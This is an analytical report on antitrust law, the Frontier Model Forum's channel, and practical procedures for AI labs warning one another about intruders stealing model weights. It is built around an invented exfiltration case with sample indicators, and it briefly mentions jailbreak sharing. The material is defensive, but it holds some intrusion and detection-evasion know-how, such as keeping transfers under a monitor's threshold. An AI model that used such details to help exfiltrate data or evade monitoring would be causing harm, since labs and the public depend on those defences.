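Almost no one in the debate argued against labs sharing information about attackers. Kanter said that legitimate security collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". The Indian Express reported that several antitrust experts pointed to the 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, likewise said that his company did not need an antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been going on for several weeks. Asianet Newsable, which relayed Bloomberg's report, added that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane's remark is evidence that legal fear does not prevent all contact between the labs, but it doesn't show that their lawyers would approve every kind of discussion.

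These critics mostly argued that an exemption is unnecessary rather than harmful. They are largely right about indicators of compromise. Their argument is weaker for distillation patterns and the capabilities of stolen models, where the 2015 Act is unclear or doesn't apply. Kanter's point about working independently also doesn't apply to warnings, because a lab working alone cannot protect itself against an intruder that only its competitor has noticed.

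Exempting exchanges of information still carries some risk. The phrase "relating to" a covered risk is much looser than the 2015 Act's requirement that information be necessary to describe a threat. Two labs could begin by discussing the dangers of a stolen model and end up comparing their unreleased models. The internal controls reduce this risk, but at a small lab the same few people may handle both security and product plans.

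Congress could pass the exemption for sharing information without the one for joint delays, since the bill sets them out separately. That would resolve most of the legal doubts about sharing security information and avoid most of what Ferguson and Gomez objected to. It would disappoint supporters who want the labs to slow down together, but an exemption for joint delays needs a different and much stronger justification.

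### Where the bill stood in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the exemption was not law. Before introducing it separately, Schiff and Banks tried to attach an earlier version to the annual defence bill, filing it on 13 July as amendment 6561 (Congressional Record, 2026, on pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801*). The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it on file without a vote.

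The July amendment already covered distillation and the copying of weights as forms of unauthorised access, but its section on joint delays protected only exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating them. Ten days later, the separate bill extended protection to the agreements to delay.

According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg reported in September, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added the legislation to the defence bill. Soon afterwards, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. Both reports suggest that the exemption got into a draft, but it is unclear from Gold's wording whether it stayed there.

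*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got no further than the Armed Services Committee. In early December, negotiators were close to a final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The text had not been released, however, so nobody outside the negotiations could check whether it included the antitrust exemption.

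If Congress does not pass the exemption before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The exemption could survive the change because it has backers in both parties. Two of them, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran, help lead a new House caucus on AI safety.

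### The wait for new guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC could clarify some of these questions without Congress. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with comments due by 24 April, according to PYMNTS. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, told a conference in April that he was open to "nuanced new approaches to a new problem". He also said his team was monitoring information sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

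His successor, Stanley Woodward, went further on 17 September, saying that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI and that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting. No lab had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report. This makes it harder to believe that legal doubt was an urgent problem for the labs, although their lawyers may have preferred to deal with Congress or to avoid drawing the department's attention.

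Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

On 3 December the Justice Department published a nine-page memo about how companies should control their own use of AI and comply with existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo covered a different subject from the 2014 statement, and by 4 December there was still no public sign that the statement had been updated for AI. A lab's lawyer approving a call to a competitor that day could rely on the old statement and on the 2015 Act, which had one week left to run.

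## The Frontier Model Forum's channel and the developers outside it

A lab whose lawyers have agreed to let it warn competitors still needs a way to reach them. Six companies can use the channel that the Frontier Model Forum set up in March 2025. An intrusion aimed at model weights fits the channel's published scope well. But nothing public suggests that members have to send warnings, and several developers with weights worth stealing do not belong to the Forum.

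### From a mandate to an agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. From the start, its tasks included building secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

The earliest exchanges involved little secrecy. The Forum briefed its members on lessons from work that individual members had already published, including Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on threat actors, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum also helped notify researchers at the other companies.

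A lab that has just found an intruder needs to know who will read its warning and what they may do with it. A published jailbreak is easier to discuss because the company behind the research has already accepted any embarrassment. The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement. It announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch, and by then every member had signed.

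In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members were using the channel, and in May it published a brief setting out what they are allowed to do with the information. Its director, Chris Meserole, called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in his June testimony to Congress, published by the Forum as *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). If the agreement is separate from membership, as that phrase implies, an outside developer might be able to sign it without joining the Forum.

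### Where weight theft fits

Members may share three categories of information. The table applies them to the invented lab where the "gpu-healthcheck" program sent a model abroad.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What it would cover in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, harmful examples planted in training data | Perhaps the flaw that let the intruder in |
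| Threats | Threat actors, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators | The rented server's address, the program's fingerprint, the 03:40 logins |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously | The stolen model's ability to find and exploit software flaws |

A warning about weight theft fits naturally in the "threats" category, which the Frontier Model Forum defines as threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". Someone who copies weights without permission has gained unauthorised access to the model, and the three traces the lab recorded are cyber-threat indicators.

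How the intruder got in is harder to classify. All the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are attacks on how a model behaves, so a bug in a storage server probably fits better under "threats", as a method of attack. The label makes little practical difference because the Forum's list of permitted uses applies to all three categories.

A bigger doubt is whether the agreement covers intrusions that use common methods, such as stolen passwords or faulty software, because the Forum says it is for risks unique to frontier AI. An intruder who uses these methods to copy weights still seems to qualify, because the definition of a threat depends on what the intruder is after. But a lab may not know that at first. Suppose it finds someone reading the staff directory, who might want the payroll or might be looking for an engineer with access to the weights. A cautious member could wait for proof before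 using the channel, and a member that would rather not share could use the same uncertainty as an excuse. The Forum could remove the doubt by saying that any serious intruder in a member's network counts as a threat until the member knows what the intruder wants.

### What a recipient may do with a warning

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, and all of them have to serve safety or security.

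| Permitted use | What it allows | Example after a warning about weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving detection and building intelligence on attackers | Searching logs for the rented server's address |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improving systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse | Adding an alert for backup accounts that send data abroad at night |
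| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | Checking for the flaw that the intruder used |
| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance | Planning how to remove a similar intruder without losing evidence |
| Safety guidance development | Informing internal policies, governance and compliance | Tightening the rules on who may use backup accounts |
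| Safeguards | Improving defences against known attack methods | Retesting safeguards that a thief could learn to weaken by studying the stolen model |
| Model evaluations | Informing safety and security tests | Testing whether the recipient's own model has the same dangerous capability |
| Safe development of models | Informing training practices that close safety gaps | Rarely relevant |
| Safety research | Advancing research on AI safety | Rarely relevant |

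Most of a security team's work would fall under threat detection, monitoring and vulnerability assessments. The entry on incident response covers only plans that a company makes in advance, but a recipient that searches its logs and finds the intruder is responding to a live attack. It would be unreasonable for the agreement to forbid this, and the entry on threat detection is broad enough to allow it.

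The list leaves out sales, investment and product planning. If lab B's sales staff told lab A's customers about the break-in, or its managers brought a launch forward because of it, B would be using the warning in a way the agreement does not permit. The boundary is less clear when a safety improvement also makes B's product better. For example, A's collection of jailbreaks could help B train a model that is harder to trick and therefore easier to sell.

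The list also doesn't show whether a recipient may pass a warning on. This matters most for members that run large clouds. Suppose Microsoft receives A's indicators and finds the same program in the account of a start-up that keeps its weights in Microsoft's cloud. The start-up urgently needs to know, but the permitted use for vulnerability assessments covers only the recipient's own systems. The agreement itself may cover this case. A can avoid the problem by stating in its warning that recipients may alert any customer or supplier who appears to have the same intruder.

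### The Forum's claims and what outsiders can't check

In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It said the exchange had also helped it produce material on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses, including data for testing how models respond to them. In May it made a slightly stronger claim, that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

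These are the Forum's own claims, and it has published no counts to support them. They are believable, because security staff at six companies who exchange jailbreaks for a year will probably fix something as a result. But a single useful exchange would be enough to make the claims true, so they don't show how much useful sharing has taken place.

The claims contain even less information about weight theft. The Forum reported sharing in all three categories, so members have presumably exchanged something about threats, but that could be a profile of a hacking group that no member has seen in its networks. Most of the work the Forum has publicly described concerns the misuse of models, including its newest product, a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, including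 one for how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026. The emphasis on misuse may simply reflect that companies can discuss jailbreaks in public much more easily than break-ins.

The Forum has not published the agreement's text, so outsiders can't answer several basic questions:

- Does a member ever have to share anything, or only when it wants to?
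- Is there a deadline for sending a warning?
- How many exchanges have there been, and how many concerned intruders?
- What happens to a member that misuses a warning?
- Has any warning about an attempt to steal weights passed through the channel?

The agreement is publicly described as voluntary, which suggests that members have no general duty to share. It could still contain smaller obligations, such as a rule that members keep one another's warnings confidential. The lack of a public answer to the last question is weak evidence either way, since the members would keep such a warning secret.

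Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the Forum announced that its members had exchanged one warning about weight theft last year, customers would ask all six whether they were the victim. The Forum could avoid that problem by publishing a combined total for all three categories and the typical time between a discovery and a warning. An outside auditor could check the records and confirm that the channel works for urgent cases, without naming anyone.

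Practical details may matter more to a security team than the legal text. A channel that connects researchers during office hours is good for discussing jailbreaks, but a lab that finds an intruder at night needs someone at the other company to answer right then. The Forum has described its legal and technical infrastructure as secure and confidential, but it hasn't said publicly whether anyone monitors the channel at night. Members should know the answer, and they can test it with an exercise before a real attack.

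### Narrow and voluntary

The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that a broad mandate produces information without context or clear relevance to members, who would then stop reading it or stop taking part. A narrow scope lets the Forum bring together the people who work on a particular problem and give them what they need. Meserole made the same point to Congress when he recommended that channels focus on "signal rather than volume".

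This is a good argument for a warning about weights. Large companies constantly face attempted intrusions, most of them automated and harmless. If each of six members forwarded 200 suspicious addresses a day to the other five, every security team would receive 1,000 a day and could easily miss the rented server among them.

The Forum also argues for keeping the exchange voluntary, because sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. A company threatened with punishment might send only the minimum, or let its lawyers rewrite every message until it was useless.

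But a victim can choose when to use a voluntary channel. In the earlier payoff example, lab A warned lab B only if 0.20(*s* − *g*) was greater than *c*, the cost of warning. A ready-made channel mainly lowers *c*, because lawyers have already approved the terms and the recipients have accepted limits on how they use the information. Suppose a theft at B would do A 20 of harm and bring it a competitive gain of 15, so warning is worth 1 to A. A stays silent if *c* is 2, but sends the warning if the Forum lowers *c* to 0.5. If the gain is larger than the harm, A stays silent even if *c* is zero.

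The channel therefore helps most in borderline cases. It does less to get a lab to share warnings when that lab hopes to profit from its rival's trouble, unless it expects the others to find out that it withheld a warning and stop warning it.

A duty to share can be narrow too, so the Forum's argument for a narrow scope doesn't show that sharing has to be voluntary. Members could promise to send each other the technical indicators within 24 hours of finding an intruder on a system that holds weights. They would not have to reveal whether the intruder stole any weights or which model was involved. A member that broke the promise could lose access to other members' warnings for a year.

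Such a duty might lead a company to refuse to sign, or to investigate less thoroughly so that it doesn't find something it would have to share. Enforcement would also be difficult, since the other members would rarely learn of an intrusion that the victim had hidden. Suspending a member would leave it less protected, and a model stolen from it could then harm everyone else. Despite these serious objections, a written promise would make silence harder to justify inside the company, because the security chief could point to it when executives wanted to wait until after a product launch.

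The promise should cover only serious intrusions. The Forum notes that near misses and early warning signs usually suit voluntary channels better than formal reporting, and the same reasoning applies to sharing between companies. Requiring companies to report every suspicious login within 24 hours would again fill the channel with unhelpful reports.

### Developers outside the Forum

SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, is probably the most important developer outside the Forum. Distillers have targeted its model Grok as well as the models of three Forum members. If weight thieves choose their targets the same way, SpaceXAI needs the same warnings as its competitors.

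Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are also outside the Forum, as are Nvidia and start-ups such as Reflection. Some of these companies publish the weights of some of their models, which leaves a thief little reason to steal those weights. But the companies still need to protect the weights before publication, and they may keep their best models closed. Companies that only host models, such as Fireworks AI, may not count as frontier developers.

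According to a March 2026 copy of the Forum's membership page held by Longterm Wiki, members must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks, have safety reviews that can delay a release, support outside research, and commit money and staff time for at least three years. These conditions are reasonable for a body that writes safety practices, but they are a poor way to decide who needs to hear about an intruder, because a start-up with 40 employees and careless safety policies can still have a dangerous model stolen.

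Members have some reason to keep the group small. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is 9.6% with five recipients and 18.3% with ten. A start-up with a small security team may also receive many warnings and send hardly any. But excluding competitors carries a legal risk, because being shut out of a shared defence could put a rival at a disadvantage. Mondaq advises companies that collaborate on safety to consider whether the arrangement has exclusionary effects.

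A lab can limit the risk of leaks by sending developers outside the Forum only the intruder's network address and the malware's hash. It can share a longer account of how the intruder moved through its network only with companies that have agreed on how to protect it.

### Routes to a non-member

A lab outside the Forum could hear about an intruder in at least five ways.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Is weight theft in scope? | Status |
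|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's pilot | Other frontier AI companies to begin with | Yes, if the pilot keeps the Forum's categories | Planned, with no announced participants |
| Direct contact | Any lab whose security team the sender can reach | Yes | Available now |
| Relay through government | Potentially any US lab, and foreign labs through their own governments | Yes, if an agency agrees to forward the warning | Available now, but not guaranteed |
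| Gold Eagle | AI and cybersecurity companies, banks and utilities | Only software flaws that the intruder used | Announced in July 2026 |
| SAFE | Organisations across the AI industry | Possibly, though its focus is on incidents involving AI agents | Proposed in August 2026 |

In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies". This would be the neatest solution, but the Forum was still working on it in May and had not announced any participants as of early December, so a lab can't count on the pilot during an attack.

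**Direct contact** needs no new institution. Lab A's security chief can call SpaceXAI's, and the 2015 Act protects the exchange of indicators whether or not either company belongs to an information-sharing group. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told lawmakers that companies need channels to share information proactively with one another, in addition to alerting the government.

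Speed is the main advantage. Suppose the intruder at a non-member still has 1,250 gigabytes to copy and, after noticing that A has shut it out, raises its pace from five gigabytes a night to 200. It would finish in seven nights, so a warning that sat in an inbox for a week would come too late.

Direct contact becomes harder to organise as the number of companies grows. Twelve developers would need 66 relationships to connect every pair, but only 12 if each dealt with a central body. Contacts are also lost when people change jobs, and some companies are on bad terms. Each lab could solve much of this by publishing a security contact that someone monitors day and night, and by checking every few months that its competitors' contacts still work.

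**A government relay** is useful when two companies don't trust each other. An agency can pass on an address without naming the victim, and a warning from the government is harder to dismiss as a competitor's trick. Meserole testified that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. He also asked for clarity on when sensitive information that companies volunteer could become public.

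The agency may not forward the warning quickly, or at all. Investigators may want to watch the intruder for longer, and they may classify what they learn. Governments also sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them for surveillance. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this concern at the same June hearing, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). His example was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency kept secret and hostile hackers later used. An agency has much less reason to hide a criminal's server address than an unknown flaw, so this concern applies mainly to warnings about how the intruder got in.

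On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The standards could require an agency to forward urgent warnings to other developers, but nothing in the public account of the meeting suggests that they will.

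**Gold Eagle** is a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. AI models now find so many flaws that several companies may waste time investigating the same one. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* describes Gold Eagle as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI and cybersecurity companies, banks and utilities will coordinate their work through it, while government and industry engineers confirm, rank and repair the flaws.

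The White House declined to name the participants, but Sean Cairncross, its cyber director, said they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Some of those developers could be companies outside the Forum.

The public descriptions of Gold Eagle don't mention weight theft. If the intruder got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a lab could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, and the patch would protect everyone who uses that software. But a patch wouldn't remove an intruder who was already in a competitor's network, so the lab should also send the indicators by a different route on the same day.

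The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is so far a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group of more than 120 organisations. Its draft principles include confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses, and timely notice to any organisation that an incident affects. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that they also include independent governance, so that no single company can control the findings. SAFE would cover both open and closed models.

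A theft of weights could count as an AI security incident under SAFE, and peer labs need the timely notice it promises. But Nvidia presented SAFE as a way to learn from incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supported it because these failures often leave no flaw to patch and no signature to search for. Intruders who steal weights usually leave traces, so their targets need to receive those details quickly more than they need a shared study of what went wrong. SAFE's organisers could add a channel for urgent warnings while the rules are still a draft.

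Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on established trust is quicker. He runs one of those channels, but his advice makes sense for emergencies, when a security team that has to choose among five channels may choose badly. It works less well for companies that the existing channels leave out, which makes the Forum's pilot more important.

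Other agreements bring Forum members and outsiders together but give them no way to send warnings. SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September alongside four Forum members, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Their security chiefs could at least use these meetings to exchange contact details.

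In November Mistral joined Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in signing a French appeal that supports better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the appeal lacked any means of enforcement.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which is separate from SAFE. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine its members. If SAFA gains similar powers, it could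 require companies to warn one another and punish those that don't, which a voluntary agreement can't easily do. However, the reported plan concerns safety standards, and it is too early to know whether SAFA will cover intrusions.

For now, a lab with an urgent warning should alert Forum members through the Forum and call the most exposed developers outside it directly, giving both the same short list of indicators. It can also send the government a copy in case a call goes unanswered.

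### Would a US lab warn a Chinese one?

When American labs discuss Chinese developers with each other, it is mostly as suspects. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the exchange of distillation data through the Forum as a joint effort by American companies to protect their commercial edge over Chinese rivals. An executive who approved a call to one of those rivals would have to explain it to colleagues and perhaps to Congress.

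A US lab could still have a selfish reason to call. At the June hearing, Meserole estimated that the gap between leading American models and comparable foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to roughly 4–6. If he is right, a criminal gang that steals a Chinese lab's best model could do almost as much damage to American hospitals as one that steals an American model. The wider harm *s* can therefore be large even when the victim is a competitor the US lab would like to see fail.

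This reason is weaker for the many Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, because a gang that steals such a model a month before its release gets it only a month early. The reason is stronger for a model that the developer has kept closed, especially if the model was kept closed because it was dangerous.

Whether an American lab should warn a Chinese one depends mostly on who the intruder is. If the intruder works for the Chinese state, a warning would probably protect nobody and might reach the intruder, but if the intruder is a gang that sells to anyone, the Chinese lab is much more likely to be another victim. The American lab often won't know which it is facing. If it learns that the intruder's rented server also exchanges data with a Chinese lab's network, the intruder may be stealing from that lab too, or may be delivering stolen weights to it. In the second case, a warning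 would reveal to the buyer that someone had found the server.

The American lab should therefore remove the intruder from its network and secure the evidence before it contacts anyone in China. It should also ask investigators whether a warning would harm their case. Its lawyers will ask about export controls and whether the Chinese government directs and controls the recipient, since the 2015 Act's exemption does not cover exchanges with companies under that control.

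If the lab does send something, an address and a file fingerprint are enough. The intruder already knows both, so they reveal little even if the message reaches the wrong people. The lab should leave out any unpatched flaw, because the recipient or its government could use it against others.

Publishing the indicators is often simpler than calling. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the June hearing that her team publishes findings that could help defenders, including a quarterly report on AI threats. A public notice reaches Chinese labs without private dealings with them, as well as start-ups that nobody thought to phone. The intruder can read it too, so it should come after the privately warned labs have had time to search. If the victim wants to stay anonymous, a security company can publish the indicators on its behalf.

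## Writing a warning and acting on one

A good warning gives a competitor's security team something to search for within hours and reveals almost nothing about the sender's models. The people writing it are usually still dealing with their own break-in, so a lab should settle the procedure in advance.

The official guides to threat sharing are for organisations in general, but most of their advice suits AI labs. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to prepare, protect and use threat information. In *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Justice Department (DOJ) give non-binding advice on which details the 2015 Act protects.

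The most recent guide, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), treats incident response as part of managing overall cybersecurity risk, with a short section on who should do what during an attack. The guide has few step-by-step instructions because the details change too often for a fixed document, according to NIST's *Incident Response* page.

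### Preparing the first notice

The sender should first check that the indicators are real. A sender who finds "gpu-healthcheck" on a storage server should ask the server's owners and its manufacturer whether the program is theirs. They should also ask the security chief whether the lab has hired anyone to test its defences. The sender should then look for a second record that supports the first. For example, if the server's logs show a login at 03:40, the network logs should show data leaving soon afterwards.

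The lab should check the internet address separately, because a hosting company may put hundreds of websites behind one address or give it to a new customer next month. The warning should therefore include a recent date on which the intruder used the address. All this work might take an hour or two, and the lab can do it before it knows how the intruder got in.

Next, the lab has to separate the details a peer can act on from those that describe the lab itself. Johnson and colleagues say indicators should be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. An analyst at another company should be able to run a search from the warning without asking any questions.

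A peer can search more easily if the warning also describes normal behaviour, which DHS and DOJ allow when it helps to identify the threat. For example, if the warning says that the backup account normally copies data only between the lab's own buildings, the peer can see why a connection to an outside server is strange.

However, Johnson and colleagues warn that network indicators are often more sensitive together than separately, because together they show how an organisation's systems connect. The lab should therefore remove its own internal addresses from the warning. If the peer needs to follow the intruder from one machine to another, the lab can label the machines "server A" and "server B" and use those labels consistently.

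It should also send selected log entries rather than the whole log. According to DHS and DOJ, the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably include much that the 2015 Act doesn't cover, and so would bulk network logs.

The lab must also remove unrelated personal information, as the Act requires. A job title is usually as useful as a name, but recipients sometimes need the exact account. If an intruder sends malicious emails from one hijacked address at a large company, for example, recipients need that address because they can't block everyone who works there. A sender that knowingly leaves unrelated personal details in a warning loses the Act's protection for it, including a rule that courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing.

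### Confidence and limits on sharing

Each claim in the warning needs its own level of confidence. The lab may be certain that a program sent data to a particular address but only suspect who controls that address. A single label such as "high confidence" at the top of the page would hide that difference.

Johnson and colleagues also recommend telling recipients how the sender collected the data, including which tool it used. This conflicts with their concern that shared logs can reveal an organisation's detection methods and help attackers adapt. A lab can usually satisfy both by writing "from network logs" and omitting the name and settings of its monitoring software.

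The sender then has to limit who may see the warning. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. In the version Johnson and colleagues reproduce, red information stays with the people in the conversation, and amber information may go to the recipient's organisation and to customers who need it to protect themselves. Green information may circulate within the industry, and white information may go to anyone. A 2022 revision renamed white "clear" and added a stricter amber label that excludes customers.

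A red label is too restrictive for an urgent warning, because the person who takes the call has to tell the colleagues who search the logs. Ordinary amber fits better. It would also let a cloud provider alert a customer who appears to have the same intruder. The sender can add limits, such as excluding the recipient's sales and product staff.

A sender can also put the most sensitive details in a separate part of the document, a practice called tear-line reporting. It could then send the whole document to Forum members and only the indicators to developers outside the Forum, without writing a second warning.

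### An internal note and the rival's version

Suppose the investigators in the invented "gpu-healthcheck" case have written an internal note that lists 11 facts. The stolen model is called Orion, and the lab buys its backup software from a supplier called Quillback.

| Fact in the internal note | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program called "gpu-healthcheck" runs on a storage server, and the lab has its fingerprint | Keep | A peer can search all its machines for the fingerprint, and for the name as a weaker clue |
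| The program sends data to a rented server at 203.0.113.47 | Keep | The address belongs to the intruder's equipment and reveals nothing about the lab |
| It logs in at 03:40 every night through the account "orion-backup" | Blur | The type of account and the time help a search, but the account name includes the name of an unreleased model |
| It has sent five gigabytes a night for 400 nights | Blur | Multiplying the two numbers gives the size of the model |
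| The intruder now has all of Orion's weights | Blur | Peers need to know that the intruder wants weights, but not that the theft succeeded |
| Orion goes on sale in March and costs half as much to run as the current model | Cut | A release date and a cost don't help anyone find an intruder |
| The intruder probably used a maintenance password that the lab had given only to Quillback | Blur for now | Peers should check their backup suppliers, but the lab hasn't confirmed a breach at Quillback |
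| Two engineers were using the same server at 03:40, and investigators have cleared them | Cut | Their names are personal information unrelated to the threat |
| The intruder looked up four backup administrators in the staff directory | Blur | The job title shows peers which of their own staff the intruder may target |
| A new monitor that flags transfers above four gigabytes caught the program | Cut | If this leaked, the intruder could keep every transfer below four gigabytes |
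| An analyst suspects a foreign intelligence service, because the code resembles an older tool | Cut for now | It is a guess, and peers can search without it |

The rival would receive something like this:

> **Notice 1, 18:00 UTC. TLP:AMBER.** This notice is for your security team only, except that you may alert a customer or supplier who appears to have the same intruder. An intruder has targeted a server where we store model weights. We have confirmed that a program called "gpu-healthcheck" uses a backup account in the middle of our night to send a few gigabytes to 203.0.113.47, most recently last night. The program's fingerprint is attached. We have also confirmed that the intruder looked up backup administrators in our staff directory. The intruder likely got in through an outside backup supplier's maintenance login. Please don't connect to 203.0.113.47 or upload the program to a public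 scanning service. Please search the last 18 months of logs and reply by 22:00 UTC, even if you find nothing. We plan to block 203.0.113.47 at that time and will send an update.

The rival can guess that some data left the lab, but it can't tell how much or whether the intruder has a usable model. The notice gives only the latest date for the address, because a full list of dates would show how long the intruder stayed. Asking for 18 months of logs in every warning also helps hide the length of the stay. If the rival asks whether the theft succeeded, the lab can decline to answer, but it shouldn't falsely deny the theft. A lie would probably come out later and make the lab's next warning less believable.

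The lab omits the theft's success from its warning for commercial rather than legal reasons, since the 2015 Act would protect the disclosure. DHS and DOJ give the example of an engineering company that warns companies with similar files by describing the types of files an intruder took. The government would still learn of the successful theft from the lab's separate notice about the stolen model.

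Deciding whether to name Quillback is harder, because its name may be the most useful fact in the note. DHS and DOJ give a nearly identical example, in which a company names its provider after confirming that someone's misuse of a password points to a breach at the provider. The lab should therefore call Quillback immediately and name it as soon as the evidence is good enough.

### Sending corrections

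A first notice will often contain mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that mandatory reports to authorities may be premature and unreliable if the deadline is set as though the company had already finished its analysis. A warning can go out early because it doesn't have to explain the whole attack.

At 22:00, notice 2 could report that Quillback has confirmed a breach and that every customer should change the passwords it holds. The next morning, notice 3 might withdraw the program's name as an indicator because one recipient found a legitimate hardware tool with the same name. Each notice should have a number and state what has changed. Otherwise, some recipients will keep searching for the wrong thing or blocking a harmless address.

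The restrictions need updating too. In the first notice, the sender asks recipients not to connect to the rented server because the intruder might notice a new visitor. Johnson and colleagues describe similar markings for information under investigation and recommend a way to relax them later. Once the labs have removed the intruder, the sender could change the label to green and give the date. It could eventually publish a general rule for detecting backup accounts that behave like this one. The proposed exchange SAFE might be a suitable place for it, since Muncaster reports that its organisers envisage publishing detection rules.

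### What the recipient should do

The recipient should first check that the warning is genuine. An attacker could invent one to get a lab to block an important supplier, open an infected file or describe its defences. The duty officer should call the sender on a number the lab already has, ignoring any number in the message, and verify the digital signature if there is one. This takes a few minutes if the labs have kept their contacts up to date.

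An anonymous warning is harder to check. The Forum or a government agency can confirm that it knows the sender, but recipients may still trust the warning less. Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients may also be unable to tell whether two anonymous reports are independent. If the Forum and an agency both relay the same lab's notice, a recipient might think there are two victims.

Next, the recipient should preserve its logs, preferably before more than a few people know about the warning. Many companies delete logs automatically after a set period. If the recipient keeps its logs for 90 days and the intruder arrived 150 days ago, the search can still find the nightly transfers but not how the intruder got in.

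Searching for the address and the fingerprint is quick, but the intruder may have changed both. The recipient should therefore also search for the behaviour, such as any backup account that sends gigabytes to an outside server at night. This takes longer and produces more false matches.

If the recipient finds the intruder, it has to decide whether to cut the connection at once. In the invented case, waiting one more night would let the intruder take another five gigabytes of a two-terabyte model, or 0.25%. That loss may be acceptable if the extra time helps investigators find the intruder's other ways in. But the intruder could speed up to 200 gigabytes a night, or 10% of the model. The recipient can reduce this risk by capping how much data the server may send while the investigators work.

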